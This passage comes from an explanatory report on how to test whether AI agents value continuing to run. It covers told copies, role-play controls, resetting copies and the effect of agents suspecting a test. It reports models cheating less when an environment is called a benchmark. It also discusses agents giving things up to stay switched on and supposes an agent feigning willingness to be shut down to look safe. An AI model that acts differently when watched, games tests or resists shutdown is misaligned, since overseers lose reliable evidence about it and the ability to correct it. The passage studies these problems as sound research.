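Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted both changes and roughly how large they would be. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state in GPT-4 from a continuation of the text, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4 lacked such a state. Schulz and Scheuber also examined 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or induced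 comparable states in them. None of the studies on models trained on text had tested and ruled out the possibility that the model was just continuing the text.

Predictions based on a description are less useful if the preference for running comes from training with rewards. In that case, Schulz and Scheuber recommend using a *told copy*, a copy of the model from before the training that reads an account of it instead of going through it. If the told copy also gives something up to keep running, the researchers haven't shown that the rewards themselves made a difference. If it doesn't, they need to check that it can use such a description in another task.

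Testing a told copy doesn't rule out that rewards strengthened a character the model already knew. Researchers can test this by asking an untrained copy to play a machine that wants to stay on, or by removing the internal feature linked to that character from the trained model. If the untrained copy makes the same choices as the trained model, or the trained model stops giving things up to stay on once the feature is removed, the character is a likely explanation.

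### When the agent suspects a test

Unlike a rat in an experiment on habits, an advanced language model often suspects that it is being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs of one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

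A model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line that called the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment with a single environment, but it shows that a model's good behaviour in an obvious test could be misleading.

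The effect is harder to estimate across many situations. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during safety tests. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the analysis linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. But cheema notes that Anthropic said little or nothing about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

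The full devaluation design makes this problem worse because an office where no work has any worth, but the robot can pay to stay switched on, doesn't look like an ordinary office. An agent that valued running might guess the purpose of the choice and let itself be switched off to look safe. Experimenters could tell some copies that this is a test and compare them with copies that weren't told, but the comparison would be uninformative if the copies that weren't told had already guessed.

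Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend counting undesired behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. This is sensible advice for deciding whether a model is safe, but it is less helpful for finding out why a model resists shutdown, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may have less reason to avoid acting out a role.

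### What is easier than with rats

An experimenter can give the same AI agent both a devalued and a normal history, or test it for habit and then restore it to exactly how it was, neither of which is possible with a rat. Schulz and Scheuber point out that identical copies of an agent can serve in every condition, with a complete record of everything they received. If learning continues during the test, the copies also need to start with the same stored experience and the same internal settings in the training program.

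Resetting can also show where a tendency comes from. If a language model keeps requesting more work only because its context is full of earlier requests, the tendency should disappear in a new conversation, whereas a tendency that comes from training should remain. The new conversation must start without any notes the agent has written for itself, since these could carry the tendency over.

Copies also make small effects easier to detect. Suppose a devalued agent gives something up to continue in 60 per cent of runs, and its control does so in 50 per cent. With 12 runs of each, the typical chance error in the difference is about 20 percentage points, which would hide the 10-point effect. With 1,000 runs of each, the error is about 2 points.

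To find out whether a training method tends to make agents value survival for its own sake, researchers would have to train many agents from different random starting points, because the starting point can determine whether an agent tends to keep itself running. Testing one agent a thousand times provides evidence about only that agent. Researchers could begin with small agents that have never learned from text, since these can't imitate machines from fiction and don't know what a test is.
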